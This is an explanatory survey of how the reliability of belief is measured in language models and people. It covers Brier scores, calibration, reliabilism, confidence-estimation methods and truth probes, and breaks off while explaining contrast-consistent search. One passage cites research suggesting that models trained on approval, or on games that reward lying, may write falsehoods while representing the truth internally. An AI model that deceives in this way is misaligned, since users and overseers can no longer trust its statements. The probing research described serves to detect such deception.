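# Measuring the reliability of belief in AI systems and comparing it with human belief

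## How the reliability of a belief is measured

The reliability of a belief is how much it deserves to be trusted as a guide to what is true. Meteorologists, psychologists and philosophers developed ways of assessing it in people, and researchers now apply the same methods to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI and its risks, found that models have become better at recalling facts but that even the leading ones still give confident wrong answers at significant rates. These wrong answers usually read just like right ones, so users need another way to decide which to believe, and this gives researchers a practical reason to measure reliability. People are a natural comparison because they are also confidently wrong at times and researchers can ask them the same questions.

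### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train the network on an enormous body of writing. At each point in the text, they compare its prediction with the actual next token and adjust the numbers slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the network continues text well, which often requires knowledge. For example, the most likely word after "The capital of France is" is also the correct one. But nothing at this stage checks whether the text is true, so mistakes that many writers make also become likely. Developers then post-train the network to act as an assistant by giving it examples of good answers, training it towards answers that human raters prefer,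 or rewarding it when an automatic checker confirms a result, such as when a program it wrote passes its tests. The finished model answers a question by drawing one token after another from its probabilities, so the same question can get different answers.

The kind of reward used in training affects whether a model is corrected towards the truth. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, distinguishes training on a rater's approval from training on a checker's verdict, which is only as good as the checker's test. Approval provides some correction towards the truth if the rater looks up the facts before judging, but not if the rater goes by tone. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, report that models seem reluctant to express doubt, possibly because they are trained on the preferences of people,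 who tend to prefer answers without it.

### The criteria

A belief is a state of taking a claim to be true, and a credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Researchers disagree about whether language models have such states. Some score a model's answers as they would a person's, some look for belief in the network's internal activity, and some hold that models have no beliefs. This dispute affects how to interpret a reliability score but not how to calculate it. The calculation requires only a claim, a number for the confidence attached to it, and whether the claim is true. The confidence may be a percentage the model writes or a probability from its output layer.

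Accuracy, the share of answers that are true, is the oldest measure and is easy to misread. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes an experimental programme of tornado forecasts for the central and eastern United States. J. P. Finley published the results in 1884 and reported that more than 95% of the forecasts were correct. He counted every correct "no tornado" as a success, but tornadoes are so rare that someone who always answered "no tornado" would also have been right nearly every time. A percentage of correct answers depends heavily on how hard the questions were, and it does not show which answers to trust.

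Confidence can give that help if it has two further properties, calibration and discrimination. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the rate of success, so that 80% of the claims held at 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and Peters, who call it sensitivity, describe a common measure of it, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means perfect separation. They show a value of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, on a set of multiple-choice questions. Either property can be present without the other. Someone who says 99% on every right answer and 98% on every wrong one has perfect discrimination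 but would badly mislead a listener who takes the percentages at face value.

A set of credences is coherent if it follows the rules of probability and logic. Someone who gives rain tomorrow a 70% chance and a dry day a 50% chance breaks those rules, because the two must add up to 100%. This mistake can be seen before tomorrow comes, so checking coherence is useful when the right answer is still unknown. But coherence alone doesn't guarantee truth, since a well-made novel is also consistent. Reynolds repeats Bertrand Russell's 1907 point that a false claim can cohere with a set of other claims.

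Resistance to error is the tendency to keep a true belief, or avoid adopting a false one, under pressure. The pressure may come from a user who insists on a mistake, a falsehood planted in a source, or a conclusion the believer would like to reach. A respondent who never revises a belief would score perfectly on a test of resistance alone, despite ignoring good arguments as well as bad ones. A fair test therefore also includes cases where the pressure is real evidence and the right response is to revise the belief.

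### Scoring probabilities

Meteorologists faced the problem of grading probabilities long before computer scientists did. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that forecasters had argued for over half a century without agreeing on a scale of goodness. The score that now carries his name is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened:

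Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here N is the number of answers, pᵢ is the confidence given to answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer was right (or the event occurred) and 0 if not. A perfect score is 0. Giving 50% confidence every time scores 0.25, and complete certainty in something false scores 1 for that item.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which the statistician Gneiting defines as one that gives forecasters the lowest expected penalty when they report their own best assessment. A forecaster whose credence in rain is 0.7 can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they report 0.7, 0.25 if they report 0.9, and 0.30 if they claim to be certain. Over many such forecasts, exaggeration adds more to the penalty on dry days than it removes on wet ones, and understatement adds more on wet days than it removes on dry ones.

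Other plausible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the unsquared distance between probability and outcome, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for honesty and 0.30 for false certainty. An exam that counts only right answers has a similar defect, because a blind guess never scores lower than an admission of ignorance. Steyvers and Peters caution that apparent over- or underconfidence in people can be the best response to the rewards on offer. A measured bias may therefore reflect the incentives as well as the mind.

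One number still mixes several virtues. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), Murphy, the later historian of the Finley episode, split the Brier score into three terms. Group the answers by the confidence attached to them. Let group k contain nₖ answers given at confidence pₖ, of which a share aₖ proved right, and let a be the share right overall. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

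reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) (pₖ − aₖ)²

resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) (aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a (1 − a)

The name "reliability" is misleading, because Murphy's term measures miscalibration and a good forecaster wants it to be zero. Resolution measures discrimination. It grows as the groups' success rates spread out from the overall rate, and a higher value improves the forecaster's score. The uncertainty term is the score someone would get by stating the overall rate every time. In weather forecasting, this term is the same for every forecaster because they all face the same number of wet days. When the question is whether a respondent's own answers are right, the overall rate a is that respondent's accuracy, so the term differs between respondents. It is 0.0475 for a model that is right 95% of the time and 0.2016 for one that is right 72% of the time, regardless of how well calibrated they are.

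Studies of language models more often report two simpler figures. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, use both. Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each, and averages the gaps with larger bins counting for more. Writing cₖ for the mean confidence in bin k:

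expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) |aₖ − cₖ|

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

Michael and colleagues report the difference between confidence and accuracy because expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show the direction of the error. An underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same ECE. Psychologists had already used this difference to describe overconfidence in people, so it is convenient for comparing people with models.

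The choice of bins affects the result. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width plus an eleventh for answers given at exactly 100%. Wide bins can hide errors that cancel out, while narrow bins hold so few answers that their success rates are erratic. Siegert explains in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* that the three terms of Murphy's split no longer add up exactly to the Brier score if the forecasts within a bin differ from one another.

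### A worked example

Suppose a respondent, human or machine, answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right.

Its accuracy is 72 out of 100. Its mean confidence is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%, so it is overconfident by 6 points. The whole error sits in the first group, where 90% confidence went with 80% success; in the second group confidence and success agree at 60%. Expected calibration error is therefore 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The Brier score is 0.198, and it splits as follows:

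- reliability: 0.6 × (0.90 − 0.80)² = 0.006
- resolution: 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.72)² + 0.4 × (0.60 − 0.72)² = 0.0096
- uncertainty: 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016

and 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198.

A second respondent who gives the same answers but states 72% confidence in each is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because 72% of the answers are true. But since its confidence never varies, that confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to double-check. The Brier score penalizes this, so the second respondent scores 0.2016, slightly worse than the overconfident respondent's 0.198.

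A third, recalibrated version keeps the first respondent's two groups and replaces each "90%" with "80%". Siegert's paper shows that Murphy's terms are differences between the scores of these three versions. Reliability is the original version's score minus the recalibrated version's (0.198 − 0.192 = 0.006). Resolution is the constant version's score minus the recalibrated version's (0.2016 − 0.192 = 0.0096).

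| Respondent | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 90% or 60% | 72% | 78% | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.198 |
| Says 72% every time | 72% | 72% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2016 |
| Says 80% or 60% | 72% | 72% | 0 | 0.62 | 0.192 |

The third row also shows why many forecasters consider miscalibration the less serious fault. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert observe that forecasters can always correct calibration statistically afterwards, but that such a correction doesn't add resolution. Anyone who knows the first respondent's record can read its "90%" as "80%", but no adjustment to a constant 72% would show which answers are more likely to be right. Reading "90%" as "80%" assumes that the record also holds for new questions, which may not be true if the subject changes.

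Measured overconfidence can be zero even when a respondent is poorly calibrated, because overconfidence in some answers can cancel underconfidence in others. If the respondent got 30 of its 40 low-confidence answers right instead of 24, its accuracy would rise to 78%, equal to its mean confidence, and its measured overconfidence would fall to zero. But it would still be overconfident in its high-confidence answers and would now be underconfident in its low-confidence ones, so its ECE would double to 0.12.

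Small samples are also a problem. With 100 questions, the gap of 0.0036 between the first two Brier scores is only about a quarter of its standard error. If the pattern of answers stayed the same, a study would need more than 5,000 questions for the gap to reach two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously. The overconfidence in the first group is easier to detect. A true 90% rate would give an average of 54 right answers out of 60, and luck alone would rarely reduce that to 48.

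### From a track record to a single belief

All these figures describe many answers, but a person with a question usually has only one. Reliabilism, a family of theories in epistemology (the philosophy of knowledge), connects the two. In the best-known version, set out in Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979), whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it, meaning the tendency of that process to produce true beliefs. Goldman reached this view by asking what bad ways of forming beliefs have in common. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce errors, whereas ordinary perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. On this view, justification also comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, because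 brief looks at distant animals mislead more often.

Several consequences of this view suit machines. A justified belief can be false, because a good process sometimes fails, and a belief that is true by luck can be unjustified. The believer does not have to be able to give reasons, because justification depends on how the belief arose. Reynolds gives the example of the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead", which can come from two different sources. A calibrated laboratory instrument with logs and standards can produce it, and so can a language model with no access to the sample, because such numbers are typical of such reports. The two sentences are true under the same conditions, but only the instrument's comes from a process that the lead could have affected.

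Goldman also applied a weaker standard to inference and memory, because they cannot be expected to turn false inputs into truths. He called a process conditionally reliable if enough of its outputs are true when its inputs are true. A model that summarises web pages faithfully meets this standard, even though its summary of a mistaken page will be false. If a study reports only the final error rate, readers cannot tell whether the errors came from the model or the page.

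### The generality problem

The theory has a well-known gap, which Goldman himself noticed. Only a type of process can have a success rate, because a single event happens only once, but any single event belongs to many types. If we describe the process so narrowly that it occurs only once, its success rate is either 0 or 100%, depending only on whether the belief was true.

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, developed this into a sustained attack. In their example, Smith, who knows trees well, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple and believes that a maple stands near the house. The process that produced her belief was an instance of vision, of judging a tree's species by its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since window glass is solid. Vision is fairly reliable in general, but identifying trees behind solid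 obstructions is mostly unreliable. Conee and Feldman argue that until somebody specifies which type's reliability counts, reliabilism is "radically incomplete" and implies nothing about Smith's belief. They ask for a rule that selects the type on principle, gives believable verdicts, and does not rely on a prior judgement about which beliefs rest on good evidence. After looking for one in common sense, in science and in the context of the discussion, they conclude that the prospects of finding one are worse than bleak.

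The philosopher Michael Bishop replied that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem, in which case it gives no special reason to abandon reliabilism. Conee (2013) rejected this reply in *The specificity of the generality problem*, maintaining that process reliabilism faces a problem specific to it. According to the topic summary on PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, it remains unsettled whether any proposed solution is satisfactory.

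Conee and Feldman's generality problem arises in everyday use of language models. Suppose a chatbot states the right dose of a drug. The process behind the statement might be the model, the model with a particular prompt, the model with a search tool, or the model with a search tool answering questions about doses, and each has its own success rate. Goldman drew the boundary of the process at the believer's own nervous system, "with some hesitation". By analogy, retrieved web pages would count as input to the process. Reynolds draws the boundary wider and rates what he calls an arrangement, meaning the model together with the prompts, records, tools and reviewers used for the task. If someone describes a model with search as "a system that answers medical questions reliably", people may trust it in cases that its record does not cover. Search can help find what a treatment guideline recommends,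 but it cannot supply a measurement that nobody has taken from the patient. Reynolds proposes fixing the description before seeing the results and dropping it if it fails to predict performance on new cases. This does not solve the problem in general, but it prevents a tester from choosing the most favourable description after seeing the results.

Engineers reach a similar position in a different way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "reliability" to mean the extent to which a system functions as its developer or user intends, which is a broader notion than truth. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that calling a system reliable makes sense only for specified users and conditions of use. He starts from conventional software, where the probability of failure is the total share of use made up by requests on which the program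 fails. This probability changes when the mix of requests changes, even if the program stays the same. A study of nine large IBM products found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. By Zhao's illustrative arithmetic, repairing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Test sets full of hard questions are good at exposing weaknesses but, for the same reason, are a poor guide to how often a given user will encounter them. Zhao offers a research programme rather than a finished method, since language models add complications that this calculation leaves out, such as answers that vary by chance and judges who err.

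The invented respondent's published figures, 72% correct and 6 points overconfident, depend on the mix of questions. Suppose the 60 confident answers were about chemistry and the 40 hesitant ones about local history. A user who asks nine chemistry questions for every history question will find the respondent right 78% of the time and overconfident by 9 points. If the proportions are reversed, the figures are 62% and 1 point.

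The same difficulty arises when measuring people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, over all or many uses of a method, from local reliability, in situations close to the one at hand. A person can easily have one without the other. Someone answering from memory in thirty seconds uses a different process from the same person with an hour and a search engine, and averaging a hundred people's guesses is a third. A claim that a model "beats humans" at judging what is true has a definite meaning only if the model, its prompt and tools, the people it was compared with, and the time and help they had are specified.

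## The view that a model's answers can be scored like a person's

On the behavioural view, to believe something is to be disposed to speak and act in certain ways, whatever mechanism produces the disposition. A Brier score doesn't depend on the mechanism either, so researchers may score a model that answers consistently by the same rules they use for people. This leaves a practical problem, because the several ways of measuring a model's credence often give different results.

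### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

Nobody observes another person's beliefs directly. Only a few of an adult's many beliefs can be at the front of the mind at once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A friend thinking about lunch still believes that Paris is in France, and the evidence is what she would say if asked or which train she would book. Steyvers and Peters describe experiments in which rats, which cannot speak, showed more confidence in a decision by waiting longer for a food reward, a pattern that closely matches the confidence people report in words.

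The philosopher Frank Ramsey turned this idea into a way to measure belief in 1926. He treated a degree of belief as how ready someone is to act on that belief, which a bet can reveal. Someone who will pay up to 70 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it rains has a credence of about 0.7 in rain. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) see striking similarities between measuring belief in decision theory and measuring it in language models, but also differences.

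A bet reveals a person's credence because the person wants to win. In Jessica's (2026) *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a humorous dialogue on a statistics blog, a speaker concedes that a model may not react to a scoring rule in its prompt, since it doesn't experience rewards as a person does. A model's "bet" may then be just another written answer. But a behaviourist can still study the choices a model makes during a task, such as whether to answer at once or look something up. One of the blog's readers compares this with a 1987 study in which the economist John Rust used Harold Zurcher's past replacements of bus engines to work out how Zurcher decided when to replace them.

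Daniel Dennett's *The Intentional Stance* (1987) is the best-known philosophical defence of this approach. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by crediting it with beliefs and desires. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, counts Dennett among the "superficialists", who hold that what someone believes depends only on facts that are fairly easy to observe, and not on the wiring of the brain. Schwitzgebel's own argument for superficialism is that people care about beliefs because they want to know what others will do, feel and infer. Suppose that some visitors behaved, felt and reasoned as humans do but had quite different brains, and that we insisted on calling their states "schmeliefs" rather than beliefs. We would soon need a third word for what beliefs and schmeliefs have in common, and that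 word would be the useful one in ordinary life.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel does not conclude that chatbots believe things. In his view the full pattern includes conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise when a belief turns out false, and he expects disagreement about machine consciousness to last a long time. He therefore proposes the term "belief*" for the pattern without any commitment to consciousness. A language model believes* that Paris is the capital of France if:

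- it consistently gives Paris when someone asks for the capital;
- it often brings in the fact where it matters to another question, such as where to find the French parliament;
- it rarely denies the fact, claims not to know it, or denies what plainly follows from it;
- it commonly draws the plain consequences when they affect what it is writing;
- it keeps to all this unless it meets new evidence.

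These conditions are deliberately vague, like the conditions for being an extravert. Schwitzgebel found that the models of March 2025 met them for widely shared facts, such as the capital of France, but not in general. He asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element lies two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first named iron, then listed the row and correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. He suggests that text like this resembles the expression of a belief* that the model doesn't have. He also warns against making the conditions too strict, because people are inconsistent too, and recommends ascribing belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand.

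*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) gives everyday practice a similar role. It argues that the way people ordinarily talk about chatbots is some reason to credit them with beliefs, though further evidence could overturn that conclusion, and that claims about consciousness call for more caution. Others ask for more than behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine a model's internal representations, which the behavioural view can leave aside, as well as its dispositions to act.

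The main lesson of belief* for researchers is that a single answer is weak evidence. If a model's answer to the same question is cobalt one day and iron the next, a researcher who asks only once will record either knowledge or ignorance, and neither describes the model well. A credence can represent this instability if there is a way to measure it.

### Token probability

*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compared 27 methods of estimating a model's confidence, 16 of which require access to the model's internal states. Most of the methods rest on four basic ideas. To illustrate them, suppose someone asks a model who wrote the novel *Romola*, and it correctly answers "George Eliot".

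The most direct method is to read the probability that the output layer gives to the answer. For a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the answer's letter. For a longer answer, *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the model gives "George" a probability of 0.60 and then gives "Eliot" 0.90, the token probability of "George Eliot" is 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54.

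Multiplying token probabilities makes long answers look doubtful, since each extra token can only lower the product. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) avoids this by taking the geometric mean. For a two-token answer with a product of 0.54, that is the square root of 0.54, or 0.73. Neither formula is always better. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared summed and averaged log-probabilities, which correspond to the product and the geometric mean, on a set of school science questions. Averaging gave a small DeepSeek model the better Brier score, 0.427 against 0.582 (lower is better). For Microsoft's Phi-2, summing did better, with 0.228 against 0.269.

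A more serious problem is that a token probability measures how likely the model is to write certain words, and the same claim can be worded in many ways. George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, for example, but any probability the model gives to "Mary Ann Evans" lowers the probability it gives to "George Eliot". The method also depends on the company that runs the model providing token probabilities. Michael and colleagues could get none from OpenAI's o3 and no usable ones from DeepSeek's models. For GPT-4o, OpenAI supplied only the five most likely tokens, so the researchers assigned a probability of zero to any answer option that wasn't among them.

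### Stated confidence

A researcher can also ask the model how sure it is, which works with any chatbot. In the example, the model might write "95%".

Stated confidence can in principle cover everything relevant to the answer, including doubts about what the question means. But models generate the number as they generate other text, and they tend to choose the round numbers that people choose. When Michael and colleagues asked models to predict lifespans and give their confidence, 91.4% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on how well models assess themselves, reports a study by Dai in which more than three-quarters of responses on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values. Dai found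 that a scale of 0 to 20 made confidence more informative, which counts against treating the stated figure as a direct reading of a credence.

Hedged answers sometimes go unscored. Michael and colleagues dropped 54 responses in which a model used words such as "maybe", because they had not decided in advance how to score them. In conversation, a listener would take such a hedge as a useful expression of doubt.

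### Agreement among repeated answers

Because a model samples its tokens at random, researchers can ask it the same question many times and measure its confidence as the share of samples that give the most common answer. Steyvers and Peters point out that the psychologist Asher Koriat proposed a similar account of people in 2012, in which a person feels sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree.

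Suppose a model answers the question "Who wrote *Romola*?" ten times, giving "George Eliot" five times, "Mary Ann Evans" twice, "Elizabeth Gaskell" twice and "George Meredith" once. The most common answer makes up 50% of the samples if only identical wording counts as a match, and 70% if Eliot and Evans are counted as one person.

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues (2024), builds this correction in. It first groups the samples by meaning and then calculates how widely they are spread over the groups. If group j holds a share pⱼ of the samples, then:

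semantic entropy = −Σ pⱼ log₂ pⱼ

The *Romola* samples form three groups with shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so their semantic entropy is 1.16 bits. Without grouping by meaning, it would be 1.76 bits, which overstates the model's uncertainty about who wrote the book. If every sample meant the same thing, the entropy would be zero. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) converts entropy into a confidence score that is 1 when entropy is zero and falls towards 0 as entropy rises.

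Measuring agreement among repeated answers needs no access to the model's internals, but it requires generating several answers to each question and judging which ones mean the same thing. The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. The method fails worst when the model makes the same mistake every time, because ten identical wrong answers look like certainty. It can also make the model look uncertain when a question has more than one right answer. For example, several different answers to "name a novel by George Eliot" may all be right.

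### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues proposed the fourth method in 2022, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The model answers the question. The researcher then shows it the question with this answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token "True", known as P(True). In the example it might be 83%.

P(True) avoids the problem of alternative wordings because the model judges one finished answer, so probability is no longer split between that answer and "Mary Ann Evans". A smaller version of the problem remains, since "True" and "TRUE" can be separate tokens. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* adds the probabilities of such variants together. Where a company withholds token probabilities, a researcher can ask the true-or-false question many times and count the replies. But the model is judging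 its own answer, so if the answer is wrong, it may repeat the same error when judging it.

P(True) also depends on who appears to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions. They placed each option in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's, then asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. P(True) was on average 16 percentage points higher when the option appeared as the model's own. The gap was 18 points for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". The options were identical in both conditions and included all the wrong ones, so the difference can't reflect better answers. This makes it harder to read P(True) as credence in a claim, since the truth of a claim doesn't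 depend on who states it.

### How the methods compare

The four methods gave four figures for the same correct answer. The table's second-to-last column shows how much each figure would add to a Brier score before averaging, and the last column shows how much it would add if the answer had been wrong.

| Method | What it requires | Credence in "George Eliot" | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong |
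|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Output probabilities | 54% | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Stated confidence | Text only | 95% | less than 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Agreement, grouped by meaning | Many samples | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| P(True) | Probability of "True", or many samples | 83% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

Earlier research did not settle whether stated confidence or token probability is the better measure. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probability in post-trained models. Steyvers and Peters cite work by Xiong and colleagues (2024) in which token-based measures were better at discrimination, meaning separating right answers from wrong ones. These findings are compatible because calibration and discrimination are different properties.

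Michael and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with a preregistered check, committing to their analysis beforehand. They compared stated confidence with token probability in GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The two measures were about equally well calibrated, with stated confidence often slightly better. Token probabilities tended to be higher, and fewer than 1% of them were multiples of 5%.

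The researchers point out a flaw in the comparison. They had told the models to reason in writing before answering. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be: C", the next "C" is almost certain, because the model only has to repeat itself. The token's probability then reflects the text just before it and may hide any uncertainty the model had at the start. This limits what the comparison can show about token probability in general, and it makes the method hard to use with any model that reasons before it answers.

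Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got a very different result without such reasoning. When their post-trained models answered in the usual chat format, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.11 to 0.42 for token probabilities and from 0.41 to 0.71 for stated percentages. The way they asked probably explains much of this. The token probabilities for the four letters add up to 1, but the models rated each option separately, so their four percentages didn't have to add up to 100%. A model that gives every option 80% has an average confidence of 80%, though only a quarter of the options are correct. Michael and colleagues asked for multiple-choice probabilities that added up to 1, and rescaled any that didn't.

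*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the other methods on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. On 50 difficult science questions, agreement among samples had the strongest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). But stated confidence worked best for choosing which answers to withhold. With so few questions, all these differences were within the margin of error. On 50 competition mathematics problems, every method did poorly, and the model gave a usable confidence figure for only three of them. Liu and colleagues conclude that there has been little systematic study of how the choice of method affects results.

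A comparison with people also has to account for differences in accuracy. Suppose a person and a model both say they are 95% confident in every answer, and the person is right 70% of the time and the model 90%. Their expected calibration errors are 0.25 and 0.05, although they use confidence in exactly the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, found that differences in accuracy often changed which of two models looked better calibrated, whether they measured confidence by stated confidence, P(True) or agreement. One of their remedies is to compare two respondents only on the questions that both got right or both got wrong. They applied it to pairs of models, but it would work equally well for a model and a person.

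### One belief or four

A critic of the behavioural view can argue that these methods measure four different things rather than one thing badly: how readily a model writes certain words, what number it gives when asked, how often it repeats an answer, and whether it endorses an answer it is shown. If the results for *Romola* range from 54% to 95%, the behaviour alone doesn't show which of them is the model's credence, or whether it has one.

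The behaviourist can reply that people are no more consistent. The speaker in Jessica's dialogue makes this point, citing a large body of research showing that the beliefs people report depend on how they are asked. The probabilities people give also often break the rules of probability, and what they say they believe doesn't always explain what they choose. Klayman and colleagues titled their 1999 study of human confidence *Overconfidence: It Depends on How, What, and Whom You Ask*. Psychologists still score people, by fixing the question and reporting it with the result.

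The case for scoring a model like a person holds only if both are asked the same question. A researcher can ask either of them to state their confidence as a percentage, but can't read a token probability from a person. Repeated sampling doesn't carry over well either, because a person remembers their earlier answers while the model starts afresh each time. Stated confidence is therefore the natural choice for comparisons with people, even if another method better predicts a particular model's mistakes.

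## The view that belief must be found inside the model

A behavioural score measures a model's belief by what the model writes. On a rival view, the writing may be imitation, error or deceit, so researchers should look for belief in an internal representation of truth. This is a pattern in the network's activity that marks a claim as true or false and influences what the model writes. The evidence for such patterns has improved since 2022, but researchers still find it hard to tell a representation of truth from a representation of something correlated with truth, such as being widely believed.

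### Why answers may not show belief

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* that training on human writing or on raters' approval can pull a model's answers away from the truth. A model trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players gain by lying, may learn to lie while still representing the truth internally. Making the model larger would probably not help, because the problem is what the training rewards.

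Herrmann and Levinstein accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations, but they argue on practical grounds that the inside of a language model is a better place to look for belief than its behaviour. Behavioural evidence is limited because the model only produces text. Researchers can, however, record every number the network computes, change any of them, and run the same input again with no memory carried over from the first attempt.

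### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, separate from the model, that researchers train to predict some property from these activations.

To train a probe for truth, researchers collect statements they can label with confidence, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They run each statement through the model and record the activations at its last word, where information from all the earlier words has had a chance to collect. The probe receives these activations but not the words. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

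p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, researchers call w a "truth direction", because moving the activations along it raises p.

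### Four standards for a belief-like representation

A successful probe shows that a model's activations carry information about truth, but that information may not function as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four standards for judging whether a representation is belief-like. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and no single standard is enough.

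- **Accuracy.** The readings should be mostly right about facts the model had every chance to learn. A pattern that responded to the length of a sentence would fail, since long sentences are not true more often than short ones.
- **Coherence.** The readings should roughly obey logic and probability, and rewording a claim should not change them. A pattern that marked both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as true would fail.
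- **Uniformity.** The same pattern should mark truth in every subject. In a mid-sized version of Meta's LLaMA-2, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in one direction and those of the form "x is smaller than y" in the opposite one. A probe for one kind would get the other backwards.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces text. Suppose that someone forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares on the opposite view.

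The uncle example comes from Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). A probe could similarly make good predictions from information that the model itself uses differently or not at all.

Researchers can test whether a model uses a representation by changing its activations. If they shift the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, a model that relies on it should start giving worse advice about what to take out in the rain. These tests are limited because nobody can fully explain how a model turns what it represents into text.

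### Contrast-consistent search

Training a probe on labelled statements has a built-in limit: researchers can label only what they already know. Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether with a method named contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it out once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
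2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. This is meant to remove the trace of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves.
4. Apply a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No".
5. Adjust the probe's weights to make the following loss, averaged over all the questions, as small as possible:

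loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Without the second term, a probe could reach a loss of zero by giving 0.5 every time. The second term squares the smaller of the two probabilities, so it favors a probe that gives one version a probability near 0. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

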